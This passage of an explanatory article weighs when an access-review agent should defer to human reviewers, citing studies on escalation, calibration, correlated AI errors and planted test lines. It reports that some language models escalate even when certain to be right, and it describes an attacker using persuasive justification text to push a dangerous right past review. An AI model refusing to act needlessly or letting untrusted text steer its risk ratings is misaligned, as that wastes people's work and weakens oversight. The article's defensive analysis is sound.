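| 10% | €111,500 | €116,000 | €47,000 |
| 30% | €163,100 | €116,000 | €65,000 |
| 90% | €317,900 | €116,000 | €119,000 |

Full human review is better than the agent alone only if reviewers miss less than about 12 per cent. The split arrangement is better than the agent alone until reviewers miss about 87 per cent, so even fairly poor reviewers help if they are given the right lines.

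Changing R, the cost of a wrongful removal, has a stranger effect. With a miss rate of 30 per cent, the cheapest choice for each group is:

| Cost of a wrongful removal | Probably needed | Uncertain | Almost certainly excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €3 | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| €3 to €29 | Keep | Remove | Remove |
| €29 to €950 | Keep | Ask a person | Remove |
| €950 to about €2,380 | Keep | Keep | Remove |
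| Above about €2,380 | Keep | Keep | Ask a person |

If a wrongful removal costs more than €950, the software should keep the access in the uncertain group without asking reviewers. The reviewers wrongly remove one needed right in twenty, and above that cost their mistakes lose more money than their correct removals save. Real reviewers would probably be more careful if a wrongful removal could stop a factory, which would make them worth asking again. A company that automates cautiously because wrongful removals are expensive should therefore also check how often its reviewers make them.

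### Systems that learn when to defer

Computer scientists study this problem under the name "learning to defer". *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a system learns both to answer and to decide when to hand a case to a person. The system hands over a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) also account for costs and ask whether language models escalate sensibly. Under their rule, a model should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the model should escalate whenever it is less than 75 per cent sure. The escalation rule above gives the same answer if the reviewer never makes mistakes.

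Researchers tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model saw how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, then made its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The accuracy at which a model was equally likely to do either ranged from 53 per cent to more than 100 per cent, meaning that some models would usually escalate even if they were certain to be right. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. Replacing an agent's model with a newer one could therefore change how many lines reach a company's reviewers, even if all the settings stay the same.

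Telling a model the costs helped most when it also had time to reason. With both, GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 87.1 per cent of cases, up from 64.7 per cent. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on, but the prompt gave it the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made up its own and was right about 84 per cent of the time. An access agent would have the same difficulty, because nobody can give it a reliable p for Dana's payroll access.

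A separate model can estimate when a language model is likely to be wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained one for content moderation, using signals such as how strongly the language model preferred its answer and whether it reported missing evidence. On a set of English texts judged by GPT-4o-mini, accepting every answer cost $127. The best simple confidence rule escalated 331 cases and cost $132, more than accepting every answer. The trained model escalated 148 cases and cost $38. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, it saved money with some language models but not with others.

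Both studies count a person's answer as correct, which makes escalation look better than it would with real reviewers. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) allows for mistakes by the senior decision-maker, a stronger AI model. Just before answering, the junior model should escalate if its chance of success is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's accuracy, γ is the penalty for asking and L is the loss from an error. If the senior is right 90 per cent of the time and the penalty for asking is a twentieth of the loss from an error, the junior should escalate when its chance of success is below 85 per cent.

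### When the probabilities are wrong

The 10,000-right example depends on the agent's probabilities being well calibrated, meaning that one in a hundred of the rights it rates at 1 per cent is excessive. If 5 per cent of the rights in the "probably needed" group were excessive, the company would keep 400 excessive rights in that group instead of 80, at a cost of €120,000 instead of €24,000. In that case, it should have sent the whole group to its reviewers, since 5 per cent is above the lower limit.

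An AI model's estimates of its own accuracy can be close on average but far off in particular conditions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80 per cent, close to its true accuracy of 78 per cent, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A company should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of access and each department.

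Automation also removes the evidence that would reveal the problem, because the company learns nothing about lines that nobody reviews. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study this in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. In their experiments, a language model answers each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers is its confidence score. On a set of medical questions, even unanimous answers were right only 68 or 79 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A system that trusted the scores without checking them incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best method, which sent more cases to experts until there was evidence that a given score was reliable.

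A company can do something similar by reviewing a random sample of the lines it would otherwise decide automatically. Checking 200 lines in the "probably needed" group would cost €800. If the true share were 5 per cent, the sample would contain about ten excessive rights instead of two, and reviewers who miss 30 per cent would find about seven of them. Companies will probably need to start with such samples, because *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) identifies a lack of good data from real organisations as an obstacle for the whole field. The 1.2 per cent removal rate at the telecommunications company can't be used as p, because it counts only the rights that reviewers removed.

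An attacker may also try to lower the agent's estimate, p. If the agent reads the justifications that employees write, a persuasive one could move a dangerous right into the group that nobody reviews. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* therefore advises against relying on a language model to classify risk when it reads the untrusted text in the request. Fixed rules should classify the risk instead, for example by sending every administrator right to a person regardless of p.

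### When reviewers run out of time

At €4 a line and €60 an hour, reviewing the 1,500 uncertain lines takes 100 hours. If the company has only 50 hours, reviewers can check half the lines properly or spend half as long on each line. With the invented numbers, a proper review saves €34 a line compared with keeping the access automatically, or €25,500 for 750 lines. Rushing through all 1,500 would save less than that if it raised the miss rate from 30 per cent to more than about 62 per cent. The company should give reviewers the lines where they save the most per minute, which means raising the lower limit while they have a backlog. The best policy that Saketos and colleagues derive also sends fewer cases to experts as the queue grows.

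A reviewer's miss rate also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Their own system tracks the accuracy of a person's recent answers and sends them fewer cases when it drops. It consistently did better than systems that ignore time, but the tests used simulated people. An access campaign would also struggle to supply this feedback, because nobody knows within a few hours which approvals were wrong.

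### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

If an agent misses 20 per cent of excessive rights and a reviewer misses 30 per cent, together they will miss 6 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated. If the reviewer misses everything the agent misses, together they will still miss 20 per cent, so checking the agent's approvals achieves nothing. This can easily happen when both rely on the same outdated personnel record. The escalation rule has to use the reviewer's miss rate on the lines she receives, which may be much higher than her overall rate.

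A second AI model used as the reviewer is likely to miss some of the first model's errors, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of AI judge shared nearly all their confident errors, so passing cases from one to the other helped little.

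A human reviewer is most useful when she knows something that isn't in the records. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the machine and the expert each have one piece of the evidence. Either alone is right half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can do better. If the machine asks the expert for the missing piece and combines it with its own, accuracy rises. In access certification, an agent could ask a manager whether an employee is still covering for a colleague in payroll, instead of asking the manager to approve or revoke the employee's access. That question is quicker to answer and harder to rubber-stamp.

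### Measuring reviewers with planted access rights

A company can estimate the miss rate, m, by adding false lines to a review list. Each describes an access right that the employee doesn't hold and clearly shouldn't, such as payroll access for someone who left payroll a year ago. If reviewers mark 12 of 20 false lines for removal, the estimated miss rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 22 to 61 per cent.

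The interval is imprecise but may be enough to choose an arrangement. In the 10,000-right example, full human review beats the agent alone below 12 per cent, and people stop being useful for the uncertain lines above 87 per cent. The whole interval lies between these thresholds, so the split arrangement is best throughout it, provided that the planted lines are about as hard as the real ones. If 48 of 80 planted lines were caught, the interval would narrow to between 49 and 70 per cent.

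Airports have used this method for years. Their software adds stored X-ray images of guns or bombs to images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Under EU rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

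At a European airport, screeners caught 88 per cent of the planted images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34 per cent to have visible flaws or to show something unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may catch such images because the images look fake, so the 88 per cent figure could overstate how well screeners find real weapons. The equivalent in an access review would be a planted right that gives a receptionist full control of the company's databases. Planted rights should look like mistakes that companies really make, with plausible dates and job histories.

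Planted items can also make people more alert. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students searched for a letter that was present in only one display in ten. They found it more often when the researchers added displays that contained it and gave feedback on those. However, when there were two letters to find, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the added displays. If this carries over to access reviews, planting only the accounts of people who have left would do little to help reviewers notice people who have changed jobs. Reviewers may also do better in a campaign with planted items than in an ordinary one.

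GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a US government audit, found that airports had sent incomplete results from planted images in every year from 2009 to 2014. In a separate programme that used people carrying prohibited items, the screening agency concluded that its earlier pass rates probably overstated screeners' true performance, and it hired a contractor to run independent checks. A company should likewise have someone other than the campaign's owner run the test, because the owner benefits from a good score.

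### Keeping the tests safe and fair

Planted access rights should exist only on the review list, because granting someone real payroll access for a test would create the risk that the review is meant to remove. The software must also stop decisions on planted rights from reaching the live system. After the campaign, the company should remove the planted rights from its totals and AI training data but keep a record of them for auditors.

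A false line lists access that a real employee never had, since a manager would notice an invented employee. Reviewers need to learn which lines were false soon after deciding on them, so that nobody questions the employee about that access. This also shows reviewers when they have missed excessive access.

Reviewers should know beforehand that a campaign may contain tests. The planted errors must be ones that reviewers could find on the screen or with a reasonable phone call. The administrator who unknowingly approved access for two former employees would have failed such a test, and retraining wouldn't have helped.

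Twenty planted lines are also too few to judge one reviewer. If the pass mark were 14 out of 20, a reviewer who normally catches 75 per cent would fail about one time in five. The planted lines would also make up almost a fifth of a list that started with 84 real lines. Planting two lines on each of ten reviewers' lists is less of a burden and measures the group's average, which the company needs to decide what to automate. If the group does badly, shorter lists and better information are fairer first remedies than discipline, because the company controls both.
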